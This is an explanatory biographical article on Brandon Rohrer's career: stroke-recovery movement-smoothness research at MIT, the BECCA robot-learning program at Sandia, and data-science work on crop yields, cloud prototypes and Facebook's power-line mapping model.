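# Brandon Rohrer's career in robotics research, data science and machine learning teaching

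## Mechanical engineering and stroke research at MIT, to 2002

Brandon Rohrer is an American mechanical engineer and data scientist who has worked on robots, the analysis of human movement and the teaching of machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of having people write them. After a first degree at Brigham Young University, Rohrer earned a master's degree (1999) and a doctorate (2002) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rohrer then joined Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and began work there on BECCA, a general-purpose learning program for robots. Rohrer later worked as a data scientist at the seed company DuPont Pioneer, at Microsoft, at Facebook and, from 2019, at iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Rohrer also built an online school, End-to-End Machine Learning (e2eML).

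### From artificial arms to patient data

Rohrer studied mechanical engineering from first degree to doctorate, with the aim of making bionic arms for people. In a 2020 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Talking Robotics with Brandon Rohrer*, Rohrer recalled choosing this goal at about age ten. At MIT, it led Rohrer to Neville Hogan, a professor of mechanical engineering and of brain and cognitive sciences, who had several projects on artificial arms. Hogan supervised both of Rohrer's theses.

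Many people who have lost an arm above the elbow turn down motorised prostheses and choose simpler ones driven by their own body movements. In his master's thesis, *Study of adaptation in amputees*, Rohrer (1999) wanted to know which features make the simpler arms more popular, so he needed an objective way to compare one arm with another. He proposed measuring adaptation. A person learns a familiar task, then the experimenter changes it and scores the prosthesis by how quickly and completely the person adjusts.

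The task was turning a crank. Once each subject was used to it, a motor-like disturbance came in: an extra torque whose size depended on the crank's position. Rohrer then fitted an exponential curve to the subject's performance, which in its usual form is

P(t) = P∞ + (P₀ − P∞)·e^(−t/τ)

where P₀ is performance just after the change, P∞ the steady level that the subject approaches, and τ the time scale of the adjustment. Only two people took part in the pilot. The amputee adapted significantly and the non-amputee showed no clear pattern, which is hardly what one would predict, and with one person on each side it says little about either group. The pilot tried out a method. It did not settle why amputees prefer the simpler arms.

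Rohrer changed direction for the doctorate partly because, Rohrer told SuperDataScience, it was clear after one hardware project that finishing a PhD in under ten years would mean moving to data and software. The data came from stroke patients who exercised with a therapy robot several days a week for several weeks. It filled stacks of zip disks, perhaps ten gigabytes in all. Rohrer wrote a small database in the programming language MATLAB, ran the same analysis on every file, and at one point had covered the laboratory from ceiling to floor with plots. Hogan advised Rohrer simply to look at the data.

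There was also an intellectual reason. Several laboratories already had impressive robot hardware, and in Rohrer's view the weak point was the software to control it. The problem was how to control a system well without a good model of it, when its parts are sloppy and some may fail. The human brain manages this with the body, despite a delay in feedback. Signals from the eye and the limb take an appreciable fraction of a second to influence the muscles, so a quick reach is well under way before its first correction can take effect. One proposed answer is that the brain plans a short burst of motion in advance and follows it with another if the first falls short, rather than steering continuously. Researchers call these bursts submovements, and in his thesis Rohrer looked for them in the movements of people whose motor control had been damaged by a stroke.

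### Five measures of smoothness

The patients moved the weakened arm from one point to another with the robot, which recorded the hand's path. Hogan's laboratory designed its therapy robots to yield easily to the patient's push, because a stiff machine would add its own motion to the recording. Researchers can use the hand's position over time to compute its speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In a healthy reach, the hand's speed rises and falls once in a bell-shaped curve. After a stroke, it often rises and falls several times, and the hand sometimes stops completely in between.

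Rohrer, Fasoli and colleagues (2002), in *Movement Smoothness Changes during Stroke Recovery*, reduced each speed curve to five smoothness metrics, in 31 patients. Rohrer, in *Evolution of movement smoothness and submovement patterns in persons with stroke*, the doctoral thesis of the same year, reports the same analysis. Most of the definitions below follow Mohamed Refai, Saes and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness metrics for reaching performance after stroke. Part 1*, who collected the metrics then in use:

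- The speed metric is mean speed ÷ peak speed. Stops and dips pull down the mean and leave the peak alone.
- The arrest-period ratio is the time during which speed exceeds a set fraction of its peak (Rohrer and colleagues used 10%) ÷ the total time.
- The peaks metric counts the local maxima of the speed curve. Fewer peaks mean a smoother movement.
- The tent metric, as its name suggests, compares the speed curve with a cover stretched over its peaks. Mohamed Refai and colleagues found the published definition incomplete and could not reproduce it, so no exact formula can stand here.
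- The jerk metric is −(mean size of the jerk) ÷ peak speed, as *Assessment of movement quality in robot-assisted upper limb rehabilitation after stroke* (2014) gives it. The minus sign makes a higher value smoother.

During therapy, the whole group's movements became smoother on four of the five metrics. On the fifth, the movements of patients with recent strokes became less smooth. Rohrer and colleagues do not name that metric in their summary, but *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* (2023) identifies it as jerk. Patients whose strokes were less recent improved significantly on it, according to the 2014 review.

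To explain the split, Rohrer and colleagues simulated recovery on a computer as a gradual blending of submovements, and the simulation reproduced the pattern. A small calculation shows how blending can have this effect. Take as the submovement a minimum-jerk pulse, the speed curve that covers a distance d in a time T with the least total squared jerk:

v(t) = d·(30t²/T³ − 60t³/T⁴ + 30t⁴/T⁵)

A pulse that covers distance d in time T has a mean speed of d/T. Its speed peaks halfway through at 1.875 d/T, so the speed metric, mean speed divided by peak speed, is 1/1.875, or about 0.53. Two identical pulses end to end cover 2d in 2T with the same mean and peak, so the ratio is still 0.53. If the second pulse starts when the first is half over, the pair covers 2d in 1.5T, which raises the mean to 1.33 d/T. In the middle of the overlap each pulse contributes 1.05 d/T, so the combined peak is 2.11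 d/T and the ratio rises to about 0.63.

The same arithmetic, with pulses one second long, gives the other metrics that have a usable formula:

| Arrangement of the two pulses | Speed metric | Peaks | Arrest-period ratio | Jerk metric (per s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second pause between them | 0.36 | 2 | 0.55 | −8.2 |
| End to end | 0.53 | 2 | 0.83 | −12.3 |
| Overlapped by a fifth | 0.59 | 2 | 0.90 | −13.7 |
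| Overlapped by half | 0.63 | 1 | 0.88 | −9.1 |

A hand at rest has no jerk, so a pause between pulses of movement lowers the average. As the pause closes, the jerk metric gets worse, even though the movement has become more continuous. The metric improves only once the pulses overlap substantially and some of the jerk of one cancels that of the other. A patient whose movements are separate pulses at the start of therapy would therefore score worse at first, while one whose pulses already overlap could improve. This fits the two groups, as well as the caution, which the 2023 review attributes to Rohrer and colleagues, that a poor jerk score does not always mean a badly impaired person.

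The simulation shows that blending is enough to produce the pattern, but something else might also produce it, most obviously an increase in speed. The jerk metric has units of one over time squared, so the same reach in half the time scores four times worse, and patients who only moved faster would appear to lose smoothness. The later submovement results count against this explanation, because individual submovements lasted longer as therapy progressed, and longer submovements improve the score.

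Later researchers objected to the units. In *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (2015), Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues treat smoothness as the continuity of a movement, regardless of its size or duration. Rohrer's jerk metric does not meet that standard, and Mohamed Refai and colleagues excluded it before running any tests. They found 15 of the 32 metrics in their review mathematically sound, including Rohrer's speed, arrest-period and peaks metrics, but these three failed in simulation. None changed steadily as submovements drew apart, the arrest-period ratio responded weakly to added tremor, and sensor noise easily disrupted the peak count. The peak count was nonetheless the most popular metric, used in 61 articles.

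Only one metric passed, the spectral arc length (SPARC). It breaks the speed curve into its component frequencies and measures the length of the spectrum's outline, which grows as stops and starts add frequencies. SPARC passed with some allowance, since it tracked the separation of submovements steadily only for delays above 0.2 seconds, and only when the delay increased in fairly coarse steps.

Jerk is still used in a corrected form called log dimensionless jerk. It is calculated by scaling jerk by the movement's duration and speed so that the units cancel, then taking the logarithm. In simulations, Mohamed Refai and colleagues found this version very sensitive to measurement noise, like every other jerk metric they tested. It did better in patients. *Measurement properties of movement smoothness metrics for upper limb reaching movements* (2024) compares four metrics before and after a month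 of intensive rehabilitation. Only SPARC and log dimensionless jerk had excellent reliability, and SPARC had the smaller measurement error. The objection is therefore mainly to how Rohrer and colleagues normalised jerk in 2002, and the oddity they reported with it was an early sign of the problem.

### Splitting a movement into submovements

The smoothness metrics bear on submovements only indirectly. The second half of the thesis tried to recover the submovements themselves from the speed curve. The assumption is that the recorded speed is a sum of bell-shaped pulses,

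speed(t) ≈ v₁(t) + v₂(t) + … + vₙ(t)

where each pulse has its own starting time, duration and size. Five pulses thus mean fifteen unknowns, and the task is to find the values that leave the smallest error between the sum and the recording.

Submovements are hard to identify. The half-overlapped pair in the table has a single peak, so a method that assigns one submovement to each peak would find only one. Methods that start from a guess and improve it step by step can stop at a solution that is better than all its near neighbours but far from the best. In *Avoiding spurious submovement decompositions*, Rohrer and Hogan (2003) argued that every method in use was prone to such false results, however convincing the fitted curves looked.

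Their remedy was a branch-and-bound search, which divides the range of possible values into regions and calculates a lower bound on the error in each. If that bound is higher than the error of a solution already found, the region cannot contain the best answer and the algorithm discards it. It keeps dividing the remaining regions in the same way until what is left is as small as the user requires. This finds the best fit overall but takes a lot of computing time. In 2006 Rohrer and Hogan published a "scattershot" alternative that needed roughly a ten-thousandth of the time.

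*Submovements grow larger, fewer, and more blended during stroke recovery*, a 2004 paper by Rohrer and the same co-authors as the smoothness study, used a novel extraction algorithm to analyse 41 patients. The smoothness paper reported 31. Rohrer recalled 44 patients when he spoke to SuperDataScience some two decades later, but the published figures are safer to use.

Over therapy, patients' submovements tended to reach higher peak speeds and last longer, and patients needed fewer of them for a given movement. The peaks of neighbouring submovements also moved closer together in time among the inpatients, who were less than a month past their strokes, but not among the outpatients as a group, who were more than a year past theirs. Overlap increased in both groups, and more so in the inpatients. Longer submovements overlap more even if their peaks stay the same distance apart, and the inpatients'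 peaks had also moved closer together. The inpatients were also the patients whose jerk scores had fallen.

Rohrer concluded that overlap might serve as a measure of learning or other changes in motor behaviour. Extracting submovements has remained difficult. Mohamed Refai and colleagues tried counting them with a search from random starting points, a simpler procedure than branch and bound, but it often failed to settle on a solution. For a movement made of eight submovements, it found the best answer once in 250 attempts, which took 21 minutes. Rudakov (2025) used deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on examples, and reported marked improvements on difficult recordings where traditional methods largely fail. The tests included handwriting, pointing and mouse-controlled games.

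Rohrer held in the thesis that all the available evidence was consistent with the existence of submovements and that no rival theory fully accounted for observed human movement, but he conceded that "there is no obvious way to prove their existence." He hoped that repeated success in decomposing movements would eventually make the question moot, which seems optimistic. Enough pulses can approximate almost any smooth speed curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that the brain issued those pulses, and a guarantee of the best fit does not help if the assumed pulse shape is wrong. The recovery data are better evidence, because the fitting procedure does not require submovements to become longer, fewer and more overlapped as a patient improves. Rohrer claimed only that this pattern gave "some degree of additional support."

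## Robot learning at Sandia National Laboratories

Rohrer worked in the Intelligent Systems, Robotics, and Cybernetics Group at Sandia in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Rohrer apparently joined between completing a doctorate in 2002 and publishing papers on BECCA with a Sandia address in 2007. *Final Report for LDRD Project 11-0029* (Rohrer, 2011) gives Department 6533 of the group as Rohrer's address in September 2011, and a 2012 symposium paper also lists Sandia as Rohrer's employer. Rohrer appears to have left in 2012 at the earliest, and perhaps in 2013, the year of the last papers in rankdblp's *Brandon Rohrer*, a publication list that does not show employers.

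The work addressed the question of how to control a body without a good model of it, which had drawn Rohrer to software at MIT. In *Robots in the Wild*, a talk summary, Rohrer (2011) observed that robots weld cars and vacuum floors well because people know the task and the surroundings in advance. When a robot has to learn its task in an unfamiliar place, it tends to fail, "sometimes spectacularly." BECCA was Rohrer's attempt to solve this problem.

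### Stored sequences and shared contexts

*BECCA*, a 2008 poster by Rohrer, divides the early program into five parts that work in a loop. The world, which includes the robot's own body, supplies the current state of the sensors. The interpreter adjusts that state using concepts already formed and the state the program had predicted. The world model stores sequences of states that recur. The agent sets the reward, and with it the goal. The planner searches past experience for a way to get from the current state to reward, and sends the commands to the world. The sensor readings then change, and the loop begins again. *Robust Performance of Autonomous Robots in Unstructured Environments*, a paper by Rohrer written in 2007, describes a simpler loop with no interpreter, in which an "S-Learning engine" takes the place of the world model.

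S-Learning is short for sequence learning. At first the program has no experience and issues random commands. When it reaches a goal, it stores the sequence of sensor readings and commands that led there. If it later meets a state from that sequence, it can issue the commands that followed. The program strengthens a sequence when it succeeds, weakens it when it fails, and deletes it after enough failures. The planner finishes a chosen sequence before evaluating the result, much as a submovement in Rohrer's stroke research finishes before the next one corrects it.

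Rohrer wanted a method that could cope with changing goals. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, so its estimates are tied to one definition of reward. A stored sequence records only what followed what, and it remains useful when the goal moves. In a 2009 paper, Rohrer, in *Model-free Learning and Control in a Mobile Robot*, stated the problem formally:

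sₜ = f(a₁…aₜ, s₁…sₜ₋₁, t)

rₜ = g(s₁…sₜ, t)

Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward. The function f, which governs the robot and its surroundings, is unknown, while g, which defines the goal, is known. Either may change with time. The program must maximize the sum of all rewards. Rohrer wrote that no other published solution existed. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because a learner that keeps its model of the world separate from the reward can in principle plan again when the goal changes, and Rohrer's own list of alternatives includes a system that learns such a model, the Dyna architecture.

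With thousands of sensor channels a state hardly ever recurs exactly, so S-Learning also accepts near matches. The 2007 paper measures the similarity of two states A and B as

similarity = N_S ÷ min(N_A, N_B)

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of channels switched on in each state and N_S is the number switched on in both. Rohrer set the threshold for a match at 0.93 by trial. On this measure a state with ten active channels perfectly matches any state that contains the same ten, however many others are on. By 2009 Rohrer had moved to the Jaccard index, which divides the shared channels by all the channels active in either state. Ten channels inside a set of twenty then score 0.5, well below the new threshold of 0.9.

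The second algorithm, Context-Based Similarity, treats two things as alike if they occur in the same surroundings. The slide set *BECCA* (Rohrer, 2007) gives the example of "great" and "very large". After processing 25 million words of English with no grammatical labels, the program grouped them because the same words came before and after them. According to the 2008 poster, the seed word "seven" brought up other numbers, and "sugar" brought up "flour", "butter" and "salt". "Large" brought up "vast" but also "small", and "father" brought up "voice" and "name" as well as "mother".

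Rohrer called these plausible groups of synonyms, but they are words that can fill the same gap in a sentence, which need not mean the same thing. A robot's program that grouped large and small obstacles under one concept would lose a distinction it may need. The plan was for S-Learning to supply sequences to Context-Based Similarity, which would merge their states into concepts and leave S-Learning fewer states to handle. In the demonstrations, though, S-Learning controlled the robots and Context-Based Similarity worked on text.

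### From a pointer to a seven-jointed arm

The early robots were simulations. The simplest was a rotary pointer with one joint, which moved in 10° steps and sensed its angle in 10° bins. Rohrer tested it with a hard stop, random delays, random movement errors, reversed commands and scrambled sensors. Its predictions approached the best possible accuracy in every case, and it reached perfect performance on a control task.

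A two-jointed arm then learned to reach for targets in a plane. Practice on one reaching task improved its performance on a second, even though the two tasks had entirely separate sensory representations. A three-jointed arm with coarse vision and touch learned to time its grasp to its movement, but Rohrer reported no score for this arm.

The hardest simulation copied the PowerCube, a commercial arm with six rotary joints and a gripper, which Rohrer counted as seven joints. Its task was to grasp a block the size of a salt shaker. The program received 4,141 on-off channels: 2,500 from an overhead camera, 1,640 for joint positions and one to signal success. Each joint could take any of 33 steps, which gives more than ten billion possible commands at every move. Random search would never have found the block, so Rohrer began with the gripper already around it and moved the starting point away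 as the program improved. A number p, from 0 to 100, set the greatest starting distance and changed by the rule

new p = p + α·(min(n_s, 2n_t) − n_t)

where n_s is the number of successful grasps in the last 100 moves, n_t is a threshold of 5 and α is 0.0025. More than five grasps made the task harder and fewer made it easier.

The arm first reached p = 100 after about 280,000 moves and was still improving at 500,000. The standard for reaching it was modest. The simulation reset after ten moves without a grasp, so 100 moves contained at least ten attempts, and five grasps meant success in at most half of them. Many attempts also started at shorter distances, because the program chose each starting distance at random between 0 and p. Still, the block's position varied by up to 20 centimetres, so the arm could not repeat one memorised movement and had to use the camera channels without being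 told that they came from a camera.

In 2009 Rohrer reported S-Learning on a real machine, the Surveyor SRV-1, a tracked robot weighing about 350 grams. It drove around a black-walled enclosure of 102 by 72 centimetres with a white stripe on each wall, and alternated between two goals, finding a high-contrast view and finding a low-contrast one. To choose a plan, the program averaged the final rewards of all stored sequences that had followed the plan, weighted by the logarithm of each sequence's strength:

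expected reward = Σ rᵢ·log(ωᵢ + 1) ÷ Σ log(ωᵢ + 1)

Here rᵢ is the reward at the end of sequence i, and ωᵢ is the sequence's strength. The strength started at a million, fell by one at each time step and grew tenfold whenever the sequence recurred. Over its first 25 goals, the robot needed just over 50 moves per goal on average, compared with roughly 250 for a robot that wandered at random. Later averages fell below ten, and some goals took only three moves, although others still took more than a hundred.

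Training lasted about 19,000 time steps, and Rohrer named long learning times as the main drawback of doing without a model. He also found that performance depended critically on which sensor signals were used and how finely they were divided. The designer therefore still supplied a good deal of knowledge through the sensor setup and the reward, though not through the program.

### Signals without labels

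*A unified architecture for cognition and motor control*, a one-page symposium paper by Rohrer from 2008, gave the biological case for this design. Every input and output is an unlabelled binary signal, as in the nervous system. A nerve fibre either fires or does not, and nothing in the impulse marks it as coming from the eye or the elbow, so the brain has to learn from experience which signals go together. A program built the same way can run any robot without alteration. The program for the rotary pointer still worked when the sensors were scrambled because it had never assumed anything about their order.

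Rohrer described BECCA as consistent with the hypothesised functions of neural circuits within the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and of those linking the cortex to structures beneath it. He also said it reproduced many features of human voluntary movement and offered plausible mechanisms for perception and mental modelling. Agreement with a hypothesised function is a weak test, because many different algorithms could pass it.

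### Features and a model of cause and effect

By 2011 Rohrer had replaced both algorithms. Signals could now take any value between 0 and 1, and the program consisted of a feature creator and a reinforcement learner. In this version "agent" means the whole program, as it usually does in AI. Rohrer (2011), in *An Implemented Architecture for Feature Creation and General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the feature creator's work at each time step:

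1. Join the new observation to the feature activity left over from the previous step.
2. Update a running estimate of how strongly each pair of inputs is correlated.
3. If a pair's correlation passes a threshold, start a group with it and add other inputs that correlate well with the members.
4. Within each group, compare the current input with the existing features. If it differs enough from all of them, scale it to length one and store it as a new feature.
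5. Multiply each feature by the input (a dot product) to get its activity. Keep the most active feature in each group and suppress the rest.

Feature activity returns in the first step, so the program can build features out of other features. Rohrer (2011), in *A developmental agent for learning features, environment models, and general robotics tasks*, illustrated this with television pictures, where neighbouring pixels correlate much more than distant ones. The program therefore forms groups from small patches of the picture without being told which pixels are neighbours, and the groups' features come to include edges.

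The reinforcement learner picks out the most active feature and adds it to a working memory, in which older features fade. It then records a cause and an effect. The cause is the previous working memory together with the previous action, and the effect is the feature that has just come to attention. If a similar pair is already in the table, the program raises its count. To predict what comes next, it gives each recorded effect the weight

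log(count + 1) × similarity(cause, working memory)

The logarithm limits the weight of common events, so a pair seen a thousand times weighs only about ten times as much as a pair seen once. The program multiplies the predicted effects by a map of the reward associated with each feature, and takes the action from the pair with the highest expected reward. On a fixed fraction of steps, it explores by acting at random instead. Because the cause holds a fading trace of several past features, the table can distinguish situations that look the same but arose differently.

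Rohrer demonstrated the program with a simulated camera that panned along a mural and earned reward for looking at the centre. The program handled 58 numbers, made up of the image's 25 pixel values, their complements and eight possible movements. Its average reward roughly doubled after about 6,000 time steps, more than nine-tenths of which it had spent forming features. Rohrer called the task trivial and conceded that a hand-designed solution would probably learn faster, but argued that a fair comparison would then have to include the designer as well as the program. He also noted that 58 dimensions were very challenging or infeasible for many learning methods. That was true in 2011, but learning programs now routinely handle far larger inputs.

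In *Biologically inspired feature creation for multi-sensory perception*, Rohrer applied the same feature creator to pictures and sound. He ran it for 150,000 steps on photographs reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, which produced 1,828 features in 264 groups, many of them resembling short bright or dark lines. It also produced 381 features from 15,000 tenth-of-a-second snippets of an Albuquerque radio station, some of which combined a note with its overtones. These patterns are recognisable, but the experiment did not measure whether they are good features. Rohrer acknowledged that a feature set can be judged only by how well it serves another task, such as collecting reward.

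### A real arm with seven joints

Nicholas Malone, a student at the University of New Mexico, ran the most thorough test of BECCA with Rohrer and others. *Implementation of an Embodied General Reinforcement Learner on a Serial Link Manipulator* describes how they connected BECCA to a Barrett Whole Arm Manipulator, a cable-driven arm with seven joints, and had it use some of the joints at a time. The arm sped up and slowed down smoothly between positions, imitating human reaching as Hogan had helped describe it in 1985.

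In the basic version of the task, they divided each joint's range into bins, and BECCA received a reward for keeping the joints in a target bin. It made random exploratory moves 30% of the time, so in practice it could get at most about 70% of the maximum reward.

| Task | Positions | On-off action signals | Moves | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint | 10 | 8 | 3,000 | 70% |
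| Two joints | 100 | 16 | 5,000 | 25–75%, unstable |
| Three joints, coarse bins | 27 | 12 | 7,000 | 60% |
| Three joints, finer bins | 64 | 18 | 7,000 | 35% |
| Three joints, roadmap | 50 | choice of neighbour | 1,000 | 70% |

With one joint, there are 2,560 (10 × 2⁸) combinations of position and action. With two, there are about 6.6 million (100 × 2¹⁶). BECCA usually positioned only one of the two joints correctly. A move took about two seconds on the real arm, so even the one-joint task would have taken 1.7 hours. The team trained BECCA in simulation and switched to the hardware after 2,500 moves.

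To handle the larger tasks, they used a probabilistic roadmap, an established planning method that picks random arm postures and links nearby ones. BECCA then only had to choose which neighbouring posture to move to. When the roadmap always had 50 postures, BECCA learned equally fast with any number of joints from one to seven.

That result is less surprising than it looks, because on a roadmap the learner works with numbered points rather than joints, so adding joints hardly changes its problem. It also helped that points around the target earned some reward. Malone and colleagues concluded that designers would realistically have to engineer the set of states and actions with care for BECCA to learn in a feasible time, a considerable concession for a program meant to work anywhere with few assumptions.

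In another experiment, a person trained the arm with no simulation beforehand. BECCA chose among three elbow positions, and the trainer rewarded the middle one but sometimes withheld the reward. BECCA settled on the middle position after about 50 moves.

### Directed robots and natural world interaction

Training robots by hand served the military purpose of the work. In *Final report for LDRD project 11-0783*, a 2011 Sandia report, Rohrer, Morrow and colleagues described a project to let soldiers give high-level commands to unmanned vehicles. At the time, soldiers drove almost all military ground robots by remote control, which kept them out of danger but took their full attention. The project proposed robots that people could instruct and train, so that one person could command several or attend to something else. It drew on BECCA and on the Sandia Cognitive Framework, a model based on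 cognitive psychology. The demonstrations used a seven-jointed arm and a mobile robot with a manipulator, and did not take place in battlefield conditions.

The mobile manipulator was presumably the CoroBot, which *BECCA* (Rohrer, 2012) names as one of two recently added machines. It learned to move its arm to a rewarded position among a few alternatives and to cover its camera with its hand. Rohrer described its performance on both tasks as optimal apart from random exploratory moves.

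The 2012 paper is mainly an argument about how AI research should proceed. A carefully engineered solution usually beats a general one on any narrow problem, and journals and conferences reward better scores on known problems, so researchers who admire generality have little reason to pursue it. Rohrer proposed working on natural world interaction, the pursuit of arbitrary goals in unstructured physical surroundings, because it requires generality by definition. A robot facing this problem has to perceive, learn, plan and control its movements together, and may need language and social behaviour as well, so researchers would have to reunite the separate branches of AI. Rohrer suggested comparing programs on a random sample of tasks and ranking mediocre results on many tasks above excellence at one.

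Rohrer chose search and retrieve as the first target, a task in which a robot enters a place and brings back a requested object. BECCA would work up to it through a growing set of tasks, and after each change to the program Rohrer would retest it on all the earlier ones, to avoid improving one skill at the expense of another. The plan's weak point is its pass mark, "adequate" performance, which Rohrer admitted was subjective and lay somewhere between chance and the best possible. He also picked the tasks himself, each slightly harder than the last, so they were not the random sample that his own argument called for. He wrote that BECCA "still falls far short of its intended purpose" but had no built-in limitation that ruled out success, though the trouble with two joints suggests that the practical limits mattered more.

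### How brain-like BECCA was

Rohrer's claims about the program's resemblance to the brain became more modest. In 2011 he wrote that he called it brain-emulating "optimistically", that its design was only loosely based on the brain, and that he did not intend it as a model of how the brain works. Neurons could plausibly carry out some of its calculations, such as picking a single winner, but he did not claim that they do.

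The feature creator has the best biological support. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to short lines at particular angles, and later areas combine their output into more complex patterns. When experimenters rerouted sensory signals to a different part of the cortex, similar features developed there. This suggests that one general process may operate throughout the cortex, though Rohrer called that idea "at most a conjecture".

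The remaining aim was to perform like a brain, and the learning times count against BECCA. The simulated arm needed hundreds of thousands of moves to become passable at grasping, whereas Rohrer noted in 2007 that people often learn a task after one or two exposures, because they can generalise from earlier ones. He defended the arm's half-million moves by pointing out that cigar makers go on improving after their millionth cigar, but they can roll a passable cigar long before that.

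## Data science in agriculture, cloud computing, power mapping and home robots

After Sandia, Rohrer worked as a data scientist at DuPont Pioneer, Microsoft, Facebook and iRobot, and BECCA became a spare-time project. By October 2025 he had moved to the software company Atlassian.

Public profiles list Rohrer's jobs up to Facebook in the same order but without dates, and two of the profiles are out of date. The one on Oracle's blog still describes Rohrer as "now at Facebook". The MIT Club of Northern California's profile places Rohrer at iRobot in its first line but at Facebook further down, presumably because someone updated only the opening. Rohrer told SuperDataScience in February 2020 that he had moved from Facebook to iRobot in April 2019. By then he had lived in Boston for "going on seven years", which suggests that he left New Mexico around 2013, about when the Sandia papers end.

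| Employer | Title | Dates | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont Pioneer | Data scientist | After Sandia, before Microsoft | Predicting crop yields |
| Microsoft | Principal data scientist | After DuPont Pioneer, before Facebook | Prototypes for possible cloud customers |
| Facebook | Data scientist | Until 2019 | Computing infrastructure and power lines |
| iRobot | Principal data scientist | From April 2019 | Faults in home robots |
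| Atlassian | Not stated | By October 2025 | Confluence |

### Crop yields at DuPont Pioneer

In Weights & Biases' interview *Brandon Rohrer — Machine Learning in Production for Robots*, Rohrer described the problem of predicting a corn field's yield from the seed, planting date, amount of fertiliser, and the season's weather and rain. He remarked that a model that could do this would have solved agriculture, or at least the yield part of it. He said only that this was "in agriculture", but DuPont Pioneer is the only agricultural company in his career.

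Rohrer and colleagues ran a popular academic model that had several hundred parameters, using its most common settings. A flat estimate, which assumed the same yield for every field in all conditions, did about twice as well.

A standard score shows how bad a result this is:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual yield of a field, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average yield of all the fields. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average everywhere scores 0. Rohrer did not say which error measure "twice" referred to. If the flat estimate was the average and the elaborate model had twice its squared error, the elaborate model would score −1.

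Rohrer's explanation was a shortage of data. The academic model did account for many interactions between plant, soil and weather, but it worked only if all its parameters were roughly right, and nobody had enough information to set them. Ordinary linear regression shows the difficulty in its simplest form. If the random noise in the data has variance σ², estimating p parameters from n observations gives the fitted values an average error variance of

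σ² · p/n

With harvests from 1,000 fields, 300 parameters contribute 30% of the noise variance and three contribute 0.3%. Crop models are more complicated than this, and their parameters interact, which tends to make them even harder to estimate.

The comparison used the model's usual settings, so the model might have performed well with better ones. But if Rohrer was right that the data needed to find those settings did not exist, that possibility was of little practical use.

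He instead started with "a very dumb estimate" and improved it a little at a time, checking it against the data at each step. He ended up with about three parameters, one for precipitation, one for soil texture and one for "something else". Because he gave no accuracy figure for this version, the story is good evidence that a complicated model can perform worse than a crude one, but weaker evidence for the model that replaced it.

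Rohrer also preferred simple models because they fail less badly. A robot or a crop model will encounter conditions that its designer did not foresee, and Rohrer's priority was that "when it performs poorly, it doesn't do horrendously bad". In a complex model, hundreds of parameters can combine in ways that nobody has checked. A flat estimate may be wrong about a drought year, but it never predicts an absurd harvest, and its user knows exactly how it was calculated.

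Rohrer also recommended splitting a problem into sub-problems wherever possible. When his interviewer mentioned end-to-end autonomy, a rival approach in which a single model learns to turn sensor readings into actions, Rohrer agreed that his preference for splitting was an opinion the field does not generally share. The case for simplicity is strongest when data are scarce, as in farming, where a field produces one harvest figure a season. It is much weaker for images or text, where a developer can collect millions of examples.

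### Prototypes for Microsoft's cloud customers

At Microsoft, Rohrer was on a team that built prototypes for companies considering Microsoft's technologies. The prototypes used each company's own data and often included a machine learning model. One colleague, Danielle Dean, later worked with Rohrer again at iRobot.

Much of the difficulty was in explaining to newcomers what machine learning could do, which problems suited it and which algorithm to try first. Rohrer's public teaching began with the rules of thumb he wrote down for this purpose.

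The data may also have been difficult to work with, since Rohrer told SuperDataScience that every data set he had looked at contained something unexpected, such as several different codes for a missing value or text in a column of numbers. He advised treating data as an adversary trying to trick the analyst. Even with clear column names, a number is hard to interpret without talking to the people who measured it. He therefore did not think that choosing the model was the hardest part, or that automatic model selection would replace custom work.

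### Finding power lines for Facebook

Facebook's infrastructure data science group had to keep the company's services running while processors, memory and, in some areas, electrical power were in short supply. At Facebook's scale, if an analyst found that storing one type of file in different locations would cut a cost by 2%, the saving might be many millions of dollars.

Part of the group worked on bringing the internet to people without it, and a small part of that work concerned electricity. Rohrer modelled medium-voltage lines, which carry power from the high-voltage transmission network to the low-voltage lines that serve customers. Network planners need to know where these lines run, but in developing countries the maps are often old, wrong or too coarse. In *A new predictive model for more accurate electrical grid mapping*, Gershenson, Rohrer and Lerner (2019) announced a model that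 estimates the lines' routes from public data. Facebook's partners were the World Bank's energy programme, KTH Royal Institute of Technology, the World Resources Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

Rohrer's profiles describe the Facebook work as using deep learning and satellite imagery. The published model uses satellite images but no deep learning. According to Facebook, the team first tried computer vision on detailed daytime pictures but abandoned it. Poles vary so much in shape that even large image sets did not produce good labelled examples, and nearby trees, shadows and similar structures hid the lines or looked like them. "Deep learning" in the profiles probably refers to this attempt. Rohrer later told Weights & Biases that good labels for some vision models cost too much to collect, and that training on poor ones can give a model "worse than no model at all".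 He did not name Facebook, but his description fits the team's attempt.

The replacement looked for signs of electricity instead of the lines themselves:

1. Collect monthly composite images of the earth at night from 2012 to 2016. They come from the VIIRS sensor on the Suomi NPP satellite, which records at about 2 a.m. local time.
2. Filter each image to remove background and reflected light, and pick out the pixels that are much brighter than their neighbours.
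3. Keep the pixels that stay lit over time, which eliminates bonfires, fishing boats and other lights that move or go out.
4. Treat each remaining point as a settlement on the grid.
5. Join the settlements by the cheapest routes, on a map where roads are cheap to follow and the search avoids water.

The last step uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path between two points. Facebook's *Pathfinder*, the code released with the model, divides the map into squares and calculates the cost of reaching each one as

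cost of next square = cost of current square + s·w

where w is the cost of crossing the next square and s is 1 for a straight step or √2 for a diagonal one. The search spreads outward from the known network and always continues from the cheapest square it has reached. When it meets a settlement, it traces the route back and adds the whole route to the network at zero cost. The next settlement can then join anywhere along the new line, so the network grows branches. The code has two other modes, one for wireless networks, where no physical line joins the points, and one for fibre cables that run from a backbone to separate places. Both would have been useful to a team planning internet connections.

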